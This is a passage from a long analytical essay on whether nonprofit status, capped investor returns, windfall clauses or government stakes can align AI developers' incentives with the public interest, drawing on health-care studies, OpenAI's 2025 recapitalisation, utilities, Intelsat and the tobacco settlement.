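The best evidence comes from health care, where nonprofit and for-profit providers do similar work. Nursing homes are a good test because residents are often too ill to complain or move. Glaeser and Shleifer cite earlier research that found for-profit homes gave residents more sedatives, a cheap way to keep them quiet.

Vikram Comondore and colleagues reviewed 82 studies of nursing homes in the BMJ in 2009. In 40 of the studies, every statistically significant comparison favoured nonprofit homes, while in three, all of them favoured for-profit homes. The rest had mixed results or found no clear difference. In the pooled results, nonprofit homes had about 11% more or better-qualified staff, and their residents had 9% lower odds of pressure ulcers. Nonprofit homes also used physical restraints less and had fewer failings found by inspectors, but these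 differences could have been due to chance.

All of these studies were observational. A church-run home may attract different residents, donors and nurses than a chain-run home, and researchers can adjust only for what they can measure. The average difference was also modest, and many for-profit homes were better than many nonprofit ones.

Mark Duggan's *Hospital Ownership and Public Medical Spending* (2000) had a stronger design because it used a change in the law. Around 1990 California began paying much more to hospitals that treated a large share of poor patients. Duggan compared how nonprofit, for-profit and public hospitals responded. Nonprofit and for-profit hospitals both sought the newly profitable poor patients and drew them away from public hospitals. The nonprofits mostly used the extra money to increase their financial investments, and Duggan found no sign that the money improved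 poor patients' health. In later work he found that nonprofit hospitals responded more strongly to the payments where they had more for-profit competitors.

Studies of conversions follow the same hospital before and after it changes form. Karen Joynt and colleagues (2014) compared 237 American hospitals that became for-profit with 631 similar hospitals that did not. The converted hospitals' finances improved more, but the researchers found no difference in death rates or most measures of quality of care. This is some evidence against Hansmann's theory, though hospital care is easier to inspect than nursing-home care, and a hospital close to converting may already have been run much like a business.

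Private-equity firms have unusually strong profit incentives. They buy companies, often with borrowed money, and usually aim to sell them within a few years. Atul Gupta and colleagues (2024) studied American nursing homes bought by such firms. These homes attracted healthier patients after the purchase, which would have skewed a simple comparison. The researchers therefore used the distance between patients and homes, which affects where people go but probably not how ill they are. They estimated that going to a private-equity home raised short-stay patients' risk of death by about 11%. Nurse staffing also fell.

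Sneha Kannan and colleagues (2023) compared 51 hospitals that private-equity firms had bought with 259 others. Falls, infections and other hospital-acquired complications rose by about 25% in the bought hospitals relative to the others. Deaths in hospital fell slightly, perhaps because the patients were younger and the hospitals transferred more of them elsewhere.

Most of the homes in the Gupta study were already for-profit before the sale, so it provides little direct evidence about nonprofits. But it supports the idea behind Glaeser and Shleifer's model, that people with more to gain from cutting costs will cut quality that customers cannot see. Duggan's findings on hospitals suggest that the nonprofit form alone may not be enough to prevent this when a lot of money is available.

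### Nursing homes and AI laboratories

These results apply only partly to AI. Researchers can compare thousands of nursing homes that operate under similar rules, but only a handful of laboratories build the most capable AI models, and no leading one has stayed a plain nonprofit long enough for anyone to measure the effect.

The people at risk are different too. If a nursing home cuts its staff, its residents suffer, and families may choose a nonprofit to avoid that. A developer that skips a safety test could harm people who have never used its products. Those people don't pay the developer, so reassuring them wins it no customers. Nonprofit status would still reduce the financial reward for skipping the test, but customers would not necessarily pay the higher price that makes being a nonprofit worthwhile in Glaeser and Shleifer's model.

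The Harvard Law Review's *Artificial Intelligence* argues that the biggest threat to the missions of companies like OpenAI and Anthropic may come from the technology industry around them, which would mean that shareholders are not the main source of pressure. A nonprofit laboratory would still need to recruit staff and get chips from that industry. Its researchers might also want to be first for the sake of their reputations, and the nondistribution constraint does not address that motive.

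A nonprofit can do useful AI research if it accepts a smaller role. The Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit in Seattle, has published language models along with their training data and code, which the leading companies rarely do. But its models have been much smaller than those companies' models, and a nonprofit that wanted to compete at the largest scale could not sell shares to pay for the computers.

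## Capped returns and the need for capital

OpenAI ran into this problem early, and in 2019 it set up a for-profit partnership, OpenAI LP, under the nonprofit's control. Investors and employees could receive returns up to a cap, and everything above the cap belonged to the nonprofit. Outsiders could therefore own part of the business, while the public would still get most of the money if the business became enormously valuable.

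### A hundred times the investment

OpenAI negotiated the cap separately with each investor (OpenAI, 2019). The first investors, including Khosla Ventures and Reid Hoffman's charitable foundation, could receive up to 100 times what they put in. TechCrunch calculated that someone who invested $10 million would reach the cap only after making $1 billion. Some people doubted that a company with such a cap would behave differently from any other AI start-up.

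OpenAI defended the multiple as a fair reflection of the risk. If a start-up has a 2% chance of succeeding and otherwise loses everything, investors need a 50-fold return from success to break even on average. A cap of 100 times the investment is generous but not absurd at those odds. The company expected to offer lower multiples in later rounds, as it made progress and the risk fell.

Along with the cap, investors and employees had to sign agreements that put the Charter ahead of their financial stake, and only directors without a stake could vote on payouts. OpenAI also said it was willing to merge with another organisation that shared its values, even if investors then received nothing.

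Most of the later caps never became public. According to Fortune (2019), OpenAI said that they would differ from the first cap and that Microsoft, which invested $1 billion in July 2019, was not part of the first round. Press reports in 2023 put the limit on Microsoft's returns at about $92 billion, roughly seven times the $13 billion it had committed by then. The forum post *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"* suggests that "capped-profit company" was too strong a description of a company that tended to negotiate caps with investors.

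The same post cites 2023 reports by The Information and The Economist that the cap would rise by 20% a year from 2025, which OpenAI had not acknowledged. At that rate, a cap doubles in about four years. If the change applied to the first investors, their cap would rise from 100 times their investment to more than 600 times by 2035 and more than 3,800 times by 2045. To reach the rising cap, an investment would have to grow by more than 20% a year, and very few companies do that for decades.

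A cap on investors' returns may also leave out what an investor earns as a supplier. Microsoft took in $10 billion from its commercial agreements with OpenAI in the three months to September 2026, according to Infobae's *Microsoft recibió USD 10.000 millones de OpenAI en un trimestre* (2026). That revenue includes payments for cloud computing and a share of OpenAI's revenue, before the costs of building and running Microsoft's data centres. An investor with a low cap could try to make up for it by charging more for computing.

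### What the 2025 recapitalisation changed

In October 2025 OpenAI replaced the capped claims with ordinary stock, which has no upper limit on its value. The holdings at closing, from OpenAI's *Our structure*, are listed below. Their dollar values assume that the whole company was worth $500 billion, because the Foundation's 26% stake was valued at $130 billion.

| Holder | Share | Approximate value |
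|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation | 26% | $130 billion |
| Microsoft | 27% | $135 billion |
| Current and former employees, and other investors | 47% | $235 billion |

The Foundation holds a warrant in addition to its 26% stake. If the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years, the warrant gives the Foundation additional shares, and the higher the price, the more shares it gets. A tenfold rise would make the company worth at least $5 trillion. OpenAI has not published the formula, so outsiders can't calculate how many shares the Foundation would receive at a given valuation.

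A tax filing gives some idea of the warrant's initial value. According to the New York Times report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026), the nonprofit held $140.2 billion of equity at the end of 2025 and $26.8 billion of rights to further shares, which are presumably the warrant. The nonprofit had begun that year with about $14 million on hand and gave away about $41 million during the year.

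The Foundation's percentage has probably fallen since then. When a company issues new shares, each existing holder owns a smaller fraction of it. Infobae reports that Microsoft's stake fell from about 27% to 25% in June 2026 and 24% in September, though Microsoft did not explain why. If new shares caused the whole decline and reduced the Foundation's stake in the same proportion, its 26% would have fallen to about 23%.

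Dilution does not necessarily make a shareholder poorer. Suppose a company worth $1 trillion sells $100 billion of new shares at a fair price. A charity's stake falls from 26% to 23.6%, but the company has $100 billion more in cash, so the stake is still worth $260 billion. The charity loses if the company sells the shares too cheaply, or gives them to staff whose work is worth less than the shares.

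### When a cap is worth more than a share

Let *V* be the total value that the company will eventually distribute, and *C* the sum of all the capped claims. Under a cap, the nonprofit gets *V* − *C* if *V* is larger than *C*, and nothing otherwise:

max(0, *V* − *C*)

If the nonprofit instead owns a share *s* of the company, it gets *sV*. The cap is worth more to it when *V* − *C* > *sV*, which means

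*V* > *C* / (1 − *s*).

OpenAI has never disclosed *C*. If *C* were $1 trillion and *s* were 26%, the two arrangements would be worth the same at $1 trillion ÷ 0.74, or about $1.35 trillion. This calculation leaves out the warrant and dilution.

| Value distributed | Nonprofit under the cap | Nonprofit with 26% | Everyone else under the cap | Everyone else with 74% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0.85 trillion | Nothing | $0.22 trillion | $0.85 trillion | $0.63 trillion |
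| $1.35 trillion | $0.35 trillion | $0.35 trillion | $1 trillion | $1 trillion |
| $10 trillion | $9 trillion | $2.6 trillion | $1 trillion | $7.4 trillion |

If OpenAI is worth $0.85 trillion, close to the price investors put on it in March 2026, the recapitalisation leaves the nonprofit $220 billion better off than it would have been under the cap on returns. If the company is worth $10 trillion, the nonprofit is $6.4 trillion worse off. At that higher valuation, the nonprofit's money divided equally among 8.2 billion people would come to about $1,100 each under the cap, compared with $320 each from its share of the company.

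The result depends heavily on *C*. If the capped claims came to only $300 billion, the break-even point would be about $405 billion, and the nonprofit would have done better with the cap even at OpenAI's 2025 valuation. Reported annual increases of 20% would instead raise *C*. Whether the Foundation got a good deal therefore depends on a figure that isn't public, although the attorneys general who reviewed the deal could have asked for it.

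The calculation also treats *V* as known, but at the time of the deal it was a guess. If *C* were $1 trillion and the only possible outcomes were $0.85 trillion and $10 trillion, the cap would be worth more on average when the chance of the larger outcome was above about 3.3%. A board that believed in its mission would presumably have put the chance higher.

### OpenAI's case for removing the cap

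OpenAI answers that a company with capped returns might never reach $10 trillion. In 2019 it said that no existing legal structure it knew of struck the right balance between raising capital and serving the mission. By 2025 it thought its own hybrid no longer struck that balance. OpenAI's chairman, Bret Taylor, said in *Statement on OpenAI’s Nonprofit and PBC* that the recapitalisation would let the company raise the capital its mission required.

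Altman had given a further reason that May, in a letter discussed in Obsolete's *Four Predictions About OpenAI's Plans To Retain Nonprofit Control*. He wrote that the capped structure made sense when one AGI project looked likely to dominate, but not now that there were many. An investor who can choose among several leading labs has little reason to pick the only one that limits returns.

OpenAI kept raising money while the cap was formally in place, but investors in two rounds reportedly got the right to reclaim $26.6 billion if it did not restructure by certain deadlines. Those rounds are therefore weak evidence that a capped company could have raised the same amount.

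The sums have grown much larger since then. In March 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced $122 billion of committed capital at a valuation of $852 billion. By July it had more than $665 billion of commitments for chips and data centres, according to a report cited in *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation* (Deutscher, 2026). It was also on course to spend $45 billion more cash than it took in during 2026, and another $40 billion in 2027, according to *OpenAI expects cash burn to surge to $45 billion in 2026* (CNA, 2026).

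Anthropic, which never capped its investors' returns, has promised to spend even more. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) takes the $900.9 billion total from the documents for Anthropic's stock market listing. Most of it is for computing, and Anthropic expects to incur about half before the end of 2030. Donors could not plausibly pay for this, given that Americans gave roughly $590 billion to charities of every kind in 2024.

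Loans can't easily cover computing costs either. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said that the company must arrange computing years before it knows how much revenue that computing will bring in. In *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, Kahn (2026) emphasises that some of the contracts may require Anthropic to pay even for capacity it doesn't use, while its customers can leave at any time. Shareholders accept that kind of risk because they gain more if the company does well, but lenders don't share in that gain and usually dislike the risk.

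A cap also costs the nonprofit more as the company raises more money, because each new investor adds to *C*. If OpenAI had raised its $122 billion in March 2026 with returns capped at only five times the investment, the capped claims would have risen by $610 billion and the break-even point by more than $800 billion. After a capped company has paid for several generations of data centres, little may be left above the cap except in the most extreme outcomes.

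A developer that sells ordinary stock may still fail to raise all the capital it seeks. In October 2026 OpenAI cut the target for its next round from about $30 billion to $20 billion after some investors reduced their commitments (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI funding round target cut to $20bn as investors pull back*). This is a weak argument for capping returns, because investors who hesitate over uncapped shares would presumably have hesitated more over capped ones.

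A better objection is that much of the need for capital comes from the race to build the next model. In the first half of 2026 Anthropic took in $16.3 billion and spent $2.4 billion on serving its customers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026). Most of its computing went to training, research and internal use. A developer that only sold its existing models could cover its costs from revenue for a while, though customers would probably leave once rivals had something better. If OpenAI has to be at the frontier, as it claims, then most of the spending is necessary.

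### The outcomes a cap was meant for

Critics of the restructuring, including Not For Private Gain, objected that OpenAI removed the cap for the outcomes in which it mattered most. The cap was meant for the case in which AGI produced wealth on a scale no company had reached before, and it would hardly have limited anyone's returns if the company turned out to be worth a few hundred billion dollars.

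In 2019 OpenAI expected that case, writing that success would generate "orders of magnitude more value" than it would owe to investors and employees. If the value were 100 times the capped claims, the nonprofit would have received 99% of it under the cap, compared with the 26% it gets with ordinary stock, plus whatever the warrant adds.

Critics can also use the funding argument to defend the cap. If investors think a $10 trillion outcome is very unlikely, a cap that applies only there costs them almost nothing, and they should accept it readily. If they think it is likely, removing the cap took a great deal from the nonprofit. OpenAI could reply that investors disliked the complexity more than the limit. Each had a different cap, and a company that wants to sell shares on a stock exchange, as OpenAI plans to do in 2027, needs shares that strangers can compare. That is a good reason to simplify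 the caps, but OpenAI could have done so by putting the same limit on every share.

The warrant is a partial concession to the critics because it pays out only if the company becomes far more valuable. But to match the cap in the $10 trillion example, it would have to raise the Foundation's stake from 26% to 90%, and OpenAI has published nothing to suggest that it could.

The disagreement is about how much the cap reduced the chance of a very large outcome. In the example with outcomes of $0.85 trillion and $10 trillion, if the company has a 5% chance of the larger one with the cap, the nonprofit can expect $450 billion on average. If removing the cap doubles that chance to 10%, the nonprofit can expect about $459 billion from its 26%. On these numbers, the nonprofit gains from removing the cap only if the cap roughly halves the company's chance of reaching $10 trillion, and nobody knows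 whether it did. If OpenAI fell behind, another developer might capture the $10 trillion and owe the public nothing, or might share it more widely than OpenAI would have.

A cap can also give the nonprofit a financial reason to take risks with safety, a drawback its supporters rarely mention. Suppose OpenAI could either grow cautiously and be worth $1 trillion for certain, or take a gamble with a 10% chance of $5 trillion and a 90% chance of nothing. With *C* at $1 trillion, the nonprofit gets nothing from caution and $400 billion on average from the gamble. With 26% of the stock, it gets $260 billion from caution and $130 billion on average from the gamble. Under the cap, the investors would lose by gambling and so have reason to be cautious, but the nonprofit is in control. Its directors could ignore the financial incentive to gamble, and their legal duties would require them to put the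 mission first.

### Limited returns at electric utilities

Investors have accepted limits on their returns in other industries. American electricity companies are the most familiar example. A state regulator usually lets a utility charge enough to cover its running costs, plus a set rate of return on the money invested in its power stations and lines:

revenue = costs + (rate of return × capital)

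A utility with $2 billion of yearly costs and $10 billion of capital could collect $2.8 billion a year if the regulator allowed an 8% return on that capital. If the utility earns much more, the regulator can lower its future prices. Any excess goes to customers, whereas returns above OpenAI's cap would have gone to a nonprofit.

Companies can pay for very expensive construction even when their profits are limited. The large American electric utilities together invest well over $150 billion a year, although regulators typically allow their shareholders a return of around 10%. But these shareholders take much less risk than OpenAI's, because households need electricity and usually can't buy it from a rival network.

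The law also protects investors. In *Federal Power Commission v. Hope Natural Gas* (1944), the US Supreme Court said that investors' return should match what they could earn from businesses with similar risks, and be enough to attract capital. A regulator who applied that standard to an AI laboratory might have to allow an extremely high return, since the comparable investments are other AI laboratories.

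In *Behavior of the Firm Under Regulatory Constraint* (1962), the economists Harvey Averch and Leland Johnson showed that a company under rate regulation will use too much capital if its allowed return is higher than its cost of capital. If a utility can raise money at 6% and earn 8%, every extra $1 billion of equipment brings its owners $20 million a year. An AI developer regulated this way would have the same reason to buy more chips than it needed, which would work against any effort to slow the AI race.

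### Intelsat's set return

Intelsat, an international consortium that ran communications satellites, is a closer comparison because many countries owned it together. The United States and a group of mostly Western countries founded it in 1964. It grew to more than 140 member countries and carried much of the world's intercontinental telephone and television traffic.

Each Intelsat member appointed an investor, usually its national telephone company. Under the permanent agreements, which took effect in 1973, an investor's stake depended on how much it used the satellites. Intelsat aimed to pay investors a set return on their capital, which was 14% a year for many years, and charged every user the same price for the same kind of service.

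Suppose the system had $1 billion of capital and one country accounted for 10% of its use. That country would invest $100 million and receive $14 million a year. But it would also pay 10% of the charges, including 10% of the $140 million that went on returns, so it would in effect be paying itself the $14 million. Members therefore had little to gain from pushing the price up or down, unlike the governments that bought cheap phosphate from Nauru. The limit did not apply to what national telephone companies charged the public. These companies often had a monopoly at home and could add a large mark-up when they resold the service.

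At first, the United States had far more influence than other members. Its representative, a private company called Comsat, began with about 61% of the consortium and managed the satellites. Comsat's share fell as other countries used the system more, and the permanent agreements capped any member's board votes at 40%.

Intelsat kept this form until 2001, when its members turned it into an ordinary company. Private satellite operators and undersea cables had begun to compete with it, and the US Congress had passed a law pressing it to privatise. Private-equity firms bought it in 2005, and it went bankrupt in 2020 with about $15 billion of debt.

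Limits on returns lasted at Intelsat and the utilities while neither faced much competition. This gives some support to Altman's claim that the cap suited a world with one dominant AGI project. It also suggests that a cap would last longer if governments applied it to every leading developer, because investors could not escape it by moving to a rival. They could still move their money to another industry or to a country without a cap.

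### Open global investment

The philosopher Nick Bostrom proposes a different way to share the wealth in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025). Companies would develop AGI and their shareholders would be free to profit from it, but people and governments worldwide could buy the shares. Bostrom also proposes stronger corporate governance, protection against governments seizing the shares, and rules set by the government of the company's home country.

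He compares this model with a state project like the Manhattan Project, a scientific collaboration like the European physics laboratory CERN, and a consortium like Intelsat. He calls open investment very imperfect but thinks it includes more people than a national project and is more practical than a new international body, particularly if AGI arrives soon. Intelsat took nine years to move from interim to permanent agreements, whereas stock markets already exist. A country that owns part of a foreign developer also has less reason to sabotage it or start a dangerous race against it.

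Part of this is happening without any plan. In November 2026, Anthropic set terms for selling up to $64 billion of shares to the public. But by the time ordinary people can buy, early investors have taken much of the gain. OpenAI's latest reported valuation was $1.25 trillion, so $1,000 invested at that price would become $8,000 if the company reached $10 trillion, before any dilution. By comparison, OpenAI's first backers could have made 100 times their money even with the cap on their returns.

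People also need savings to invest. The *World Inequality Report 2022* estimated that the poorest half of the world's adults own about 2% of its wealth. If they bought AI shares in proportion to their wealth, they would get about 2% of the profits, so it would be hard to say that the technology was held for humanity. Governments could buy shares for their citizens, but rich governments could buy far more of them. Taxes on the profits would help people in the countries that collected them.

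According to *OpenAI proposes 5% stake for US government amid Washington pressure* (Avcioglu, 2026), OpenAI's Sam Altman proposed that leading American developers each give the US government a 5% stake, to be held through a fund. The stake in OpenAI would have been worth about $43 billion in July 2026. Americans with no savings might benefit, but people in other countries, such as Nigeria, would not unless the fund also paid people abroad.

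Foreign shareholders would also depend on the government of the country where the developer is based. If an AI system became decisive for national security, that government might take control of the company or restrict what foreigners could own, even if it had promised not to. Bostrom wants safeguards against expropriation, but a government powerful enough to control AGI might be able to ignore them.

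Open investment also does not remove financial pressure from safety decisions, and could increase it, because millions of people with AI shares in their pensions would lose money whenever a developer delayed a release. Those people would also suffer from an AI disaster, so they have a reason to want caution, perhaps a stronger one than a small group of owners has. But someone with a few thousand dollars in a pension fund has almost no say in when a developer releases a model.

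## Windfall promises and recipients who come to depend on them

Open investment gives nothing to people who can't afford shares. A developer could reach them by promising, before it becomes rich, to give away part of any enormous profits. *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020) sets out how such a promise could work as a binding contract. An earlier, shorter paper of the same name (O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues, 2019) defines a windfall as profits that a firm could not earn without a transformative breakthrough in AI. The clause would take a share of the whole company's profits each year, rather than capping what any one investor receives.

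### What a firm would owe

The thresholds are shares of gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year. Fixed dollar thresholds would not allow for economic growth, and a profit of $1 trillion, astonishing today, might be ordinary in a much larger economy. As with income tax, each rate applies only to the profits inside its bracket. O'Keefe and colleagues offered the rates below as an illustration. The dollar amounts are based on current world product, roughly $120 trillion a year.

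| Profits as a share of world product | In dollars | Portion the firm gives away |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | Up to $120 billion | Nothing |
| 0.1% to 1% | $120 billion to $1.2 trillion | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | $1.2 trillion to $12 trillion | 20% |
| Above 10% | Above $12 trillion | 50% |

A firm with profits equal to 5% of world product would earn $6 trillion. It would owe nothing on the first $120 billion, $10.8 billion on the next $1.08 trillion and $960 billion on the remaining $4.8 trillion. The total would be about $971 billion, or 16% of its profits. Shared equally among 8.2 billion people, that would be about $118 per person per year.

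The 1% bracket is mainly for practice. The firm and the recipients would get used to the payments while the sums were small, and the firm would find it harder to claim later that it never meant to be bound.

In 2018 Apple's profits were about 0.06% of world product, and only Saudi Aramco exceeded the lowest threshold. Several companies now exceed it. The clause counts profits before tax, which were about $159 billion for Google's owner, Alphabet, in 2025 and about $133 billion for Apple in its 2025 financial year. Alphabet would have owed about $400 million, or 0.25% of its profits. No company is close to the 20% bracket, and OpenAI would owe nothing because it expects to spend far more than it takes in this year.

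### Whether directors may sign

The directors of a Delaware company can give its money away if they reasonably believe the gift helps the company, for example by winning goodwill, and if the gift is reasonable in size. Delaware courts use the limit on tax-deductible donations, 10% of a company's taxable income, as a rough guide to size, and a payment of 16% of profits would exceed it.

O'Keefe and colleagues answer that a court should judge the promise by its expected cost when the directors made it. They compare the promise to the stock options that Facebook gave Mark Zuckerberg in 2005, when investors valued the company at $100 million. He eventually made more than $5.3 billion from the options, which would have been absurd pay for running a company that size. But they were worth far less when Facebook granted them.

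*The Windfall Clause* estimates the expected cost of such a promise for a hypothetical firm with a 1% chance of earning $5 trillion a year from 2060 onwards. Because money due later is worth less today, the paper discounts the payments by 10% a year. The result is $649 million, about 60% more than the largest corporate donor of 2015 gave in cash. The paper's formula multiplies by 0.9 for each year of delay. The more usual method, dividing by 1.1, gives about $1.1 billion, which a large company could still afford.

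The answer changes if the windfall is closer. A developer with a 10% chance of reaching the same profits in ten years would be promising away about $200 billion in today's money. The directors of an ordinary company would struggle to justify giving up that much for goodwill, though those of a public benefit corporation might have more room. The promise is therefore easiest to defend in court when a windfall seems most remote. O'Keefe and colleagues recognised this problem and thought firms should sign early. Shareholders would normally have only three years from the signing to challenge it.

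No leading developer appears to have signed such a clause. OpenAI's cap on returns was the nearest equivalent until the company removed it. Some founders have pledged to give away their own fortunes, but those pledges do not bind their companies.

### Moving profit out of reach

A firm that owed $971 billion would have a strong reason to avoid paying. It could move its profits to a sister company that had not signed, so O'Keefe and colleagues would bind the parent company and count the whole group's profits. It could try to pay its shareholders first, but the windfall payment would be a debt, and a company may pay dividends only from what is left after its debts. If it sold its AI to a firm that had not signed, the sale price would count as profit, so its shareholders would gain only if the buyer paid more than the AI was worth to the seller.

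A firm that never reports the profit is harder to deal with. If the firm that would have earned $6 trillion spent $5 trillion of it on research and training new models, its profit would be $1 trillion and it would owe just under $9 billion. Its shareholders would still benefit if the new models made the company more valuable. The firm could also sell its services cheaply to companies that its owners favoured, as the phosphate commissioners did with Nauru's phosphate. O'Keefe and colleagues considered using the firm's stock-market value instead of its profits, because managers can't easily push the share price down without upsetting shareholders. But the firm might then owe money in a year when it made no profit.

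Investors might also prefer a rival that had not signed. The firm could still raise money if the clause had it pay the recipients in shares that rank behind those of new investors.

Even a perfectly drafted clause might fail, because a firm with profits that large would be one of the most powerful organisations in the world. It might bribe or threaten judges, or use its own AI to win in court. O'Keefe and colleagues sensibly suggest giving the recipients access to any AI that would help the firm in a lawsuit, but this would work only if someone could make the firm hand it over.

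### Who would spend the money

O'Keefe and colleagues described several possible recipients. A Global Wellbeing Windfall Fund would employ experts to find the most cost-effective projects, and could bar those experts from approving grants that mainly helped their own countries. A Windfall Trust would hold the money for every living person in equal shares. An AI for Good Fund would pay teams to apply AI to problems such as disease, under a board that might include governments, AI companies and elected representatives.

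The choice matters because a $971 billion payment is more than four times what rich countries spend on foreign aid in a year. Under the first plan, a small group of experts would direct the money. Under the second, nobody would choose among causes, and the money would pay for vaccines or clean water only if people spent their $118 on them.

A government could tax the profits instead, and the 2019 paper accepts that this might be better overall. But the clause needs only a company's agreement rather than a political majority, and it can send money abroad. A 2023 forum post by Larks, *A Windfall Clause for CEO could worsen AI race dynamics*, points out that the clause counts profits before tax, so at very high profits the donation and a steep new tax could together take more than 100%. Counting profits after tax would fix this.

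### A model of firms racing to build AI

Sharing windfall profits might also make the race to build AI less dangerous. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021) tested this in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* by adding the clause to an earlier mathematical model of an AI race.

Each firm in the model has a random capability *c* between 0 and some maximum, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. Safety slows a firm down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the firm with the highest score builds transformative AI first. The winner's level of safety is the probability of avoiding a disaster that would leave every firm with nothing. If there is no disaster, the winner gets 1 and each loser gets 1 − *e*. Enmity, *e*, measures how much a firm minds losing, from 0, where a rival's victory is as good for the firm as its own, to 1, where it is as bad as a disaster.

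When the firms know each other's capabilities, the leader chooses a level of safety equal to its lead divided by *e*, which measures how bitter the rivalry is, up to a maximum of 1. It therefore takes more risk when its lead is small or the rivalry is bitter.

The clause makes the winner donate a portion *t* of the prize. Firms may dislike the causes that receive the money, and *d* measures this on the same scale as enmity. The expected payoffs become:

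winner: *s* × [(1 − *t*) + *t*(1 − *d*)]

loser: *s* × [(1 − *t*)(1 − *e*) + *t*(1 − *d*)]

In both lines, *s* is the winner's safety. The winner and loser value the donated part equally, so a larger donation makes winning matter less. Suppose the leader is ahead by 0.2, *e* is 0.5 and *d* is 0.3.

| | No clause | 16% donated | 68% donated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of avoiding disaster | 40% | 45% | 100% |
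| Leader's expected payoff | 0.40 | 0.43 | 0.80 |
| Rival's expected payoff | 0.20 | 0.24 | 0.64 |

In the model, the leader doubles its expected payoff by giving away about two-thirds of the prize, because without the clause it would probably end up with nothing. This supports a much bigger donation than the illustrative brackets would require. Under those brackets, a firm with profits of 5% of world product would owe 16% of them, which barely improves safety in the model.

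Firms might also sign before they know who is ahead, but they then have to promise the entire prize to guarantee full safety. In the main example Bova and colleagues used, with two firms and *e* at 0.5, the chance of disaster without a clause is about 23% and each firm expects a payoff of 0.58. Signing gives each firm 1 − *d*, so both should sign if *d* is below about 0.42. With five firms, the race is more dangerous and the limit rises to about 0.67. Because this is above *e*, firms would sign even if they disliked the donations somewhat more than a rival's victory.

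Bova and colleagues also found that firms usually still want the clause once they learn their positions, though a leader far enough ahead to be completely safe gains nothing from it. They take this as evidence that an early promise is credible. The finding shows that firms would not want to drop the clause during the race. But a firm that has won no longer needs to discourage anyone from cutting corners, so it would rather keep the money unless it values the causes as much as its own profits.

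The model also assumes that the clause takes effect only if every competitor signs, so a single refusal would block it. And it assumes all the firms agree about the danger. A developer confident in its own safety work would see little reason to give away most of its profits to calm its rivals.

### Chief executives who control the donations

Larks thought the clause could make the race worse, because the winning firm's chief executive might decide where the donations went. Suppose a chief executive owns 10% of a company. Without the clause, 10% of the profits are hers. If the company has to give away half its profits, she keeps 5% and may also direct the 50% that goes to charity. She can't spend the donations on personal luxuries, but many very rich people care more about politics and causes than about buying more luxuries. Even if the company gave away only 16%, she would control about 25%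 of the profits.

Her rivals would also have more to fear from losing. Chief executives often disagree strongly about politics, and some would hate to see a competitor spend trillions of dollars on its founder's favourite causes. They might prefer the profits to go to ordinary shareholders, who could include their own pension funds.

The same warning follows from Bova and colleagues' model if the donations count as part of the winner's prize. The winner then likes them as much as its own profits, so its *d* is 0, while the losers dislike them as much as the winner's success, so their *d* equals *e*. The payoffs return to what they were without the clause, and the donations no longer improve safety. They could even reduce safety if the chief executive valued control of the donations more than profits that mostly went to other shareholders.

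One commenter replied that the sketches by O'Keefe and colleagues send the money to bodies the developer does not control. Larks answered that no firm was known to have set up such a binding trust, and that managers would probably have a lot of say in its design. Another commenter asked whether the board of directors could supervise the donations. Larks thought a board would stop the worst abuses but would let the chief executive choose between, for example, an opera house and a civil liberties group.

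Larks's own solution was for all the firms to name the same recipients in advance, possibly everyone in the world, with each person receiving an equal cash payment. The Windfall Trust comes close to this solution, which answers most of the objection. But recipients who know they will be paid can start to rely on the money.

### What tobacco money did to the states

A government or fund that receives part of a developer's profits loses money when it restrains the developer. American states have been in this position with cigarette companies since 1998, when 46 of them settled lawsuits over the cost of treating smokers. The four largest companies agreed to pay about $206 billion over 25 years and to keep paying after that. The payments rise with inflation and fall if the companies sell fewer cigarettes.

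The states soon used the money for ordinary spending. According to GAO, they put about 30% of what they received between 2000 and 2005 towards health care, 23% towards budget gaps and only 3.5% towards tobacco control. Several states also sold bonds to be repaid from future settlement payments.

The settlement also gave the states a reason to protect the companies' market share. If the companies lost sales to small manufacturers that had not joined, they could pay less to any state that did not enforce a law requiring those manufacturers to set money aside for each cigarette they sold. All 46 states passed such laws.

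The conflict became obvious in March 2003, when an Illinois judge ordered Philip Morris to pay $10.1 billion for misleading smokers about "light" cigarettes. A company that wants to delay payment while it appeals usually has to post a bond, so that the winners can collect if the appeal fails. The judge set the bond at $12 billion. Philip Morris warned that it might go bankrupt and miss a settlement payment of about $2.5 billion due the next month. More than 30 states, which had once sued the company, asked for a smaller bond. The judge reduced it, and the Illinois Supreme Court threw out the verdict in 2005.

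Many states also passed laws limiting appeal bonds, and more than 40 now have some limit. Some of these laws cover every kind of defendant, and business groups had other reasons to want them. But California's 2003 law applies only to companies that joined the tobacco settlement and their affiliates. It limits the bond to $150 million, and the legislature wrote in the law that its purpose was to protect the settlement money.

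The states kept discouraging smoking, though. Most have raised cigarette taxes considerably since 1998, many have banned smoking in workplaces and restaurants, and the share of American adults who smoke has fallen by more than half. One reason may be that the payments depend on national sales. Suppose the companies pay $8 billion a year, and a state that receives 2% of that cuts national sales by half a percent. Total payments fall by $40 million, but the state loses only $800,000, which a higher cigarette tax could easily replace.

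Dependence seems to have mattered most when a court threatened to bankrupt a company. A government that relied on one AI developer might behave the same way if a disaster led to enormous lawsuits. It would also bear more of the cost of everyday restraint than an American state does, because no other government would share the loss.

### Government stakes in technology companies

The US government has recently begun to buy shares in the companies it regulates. Mint's *See the Trump administration stock portfolio that spans more than 40 companies* counts 43 deals since President Trump's second term began, costing around $30 billion in total. The companies include chip makers, mining companies and quantum-computing firms. In the largest chip deal, the government bought 9.9% of Intel for $8.9 billion in August 2025. The stake's market value later reached $61 billion and then fell to about $41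 billion.

A fall of $20 billion makes the conflict easy to see. Officials considering a rule that would hurt Intel can now look up what it might cost the Treasury, but not the harm it would prevent.

In August 2025 the chip makers Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the US government 15% of their revenue from selling certain AI chips in China, in return for export licences. This created an even more direct conflict, because the government had restricted those sales on national security grounds and would earn money from the deal only by allowing them.

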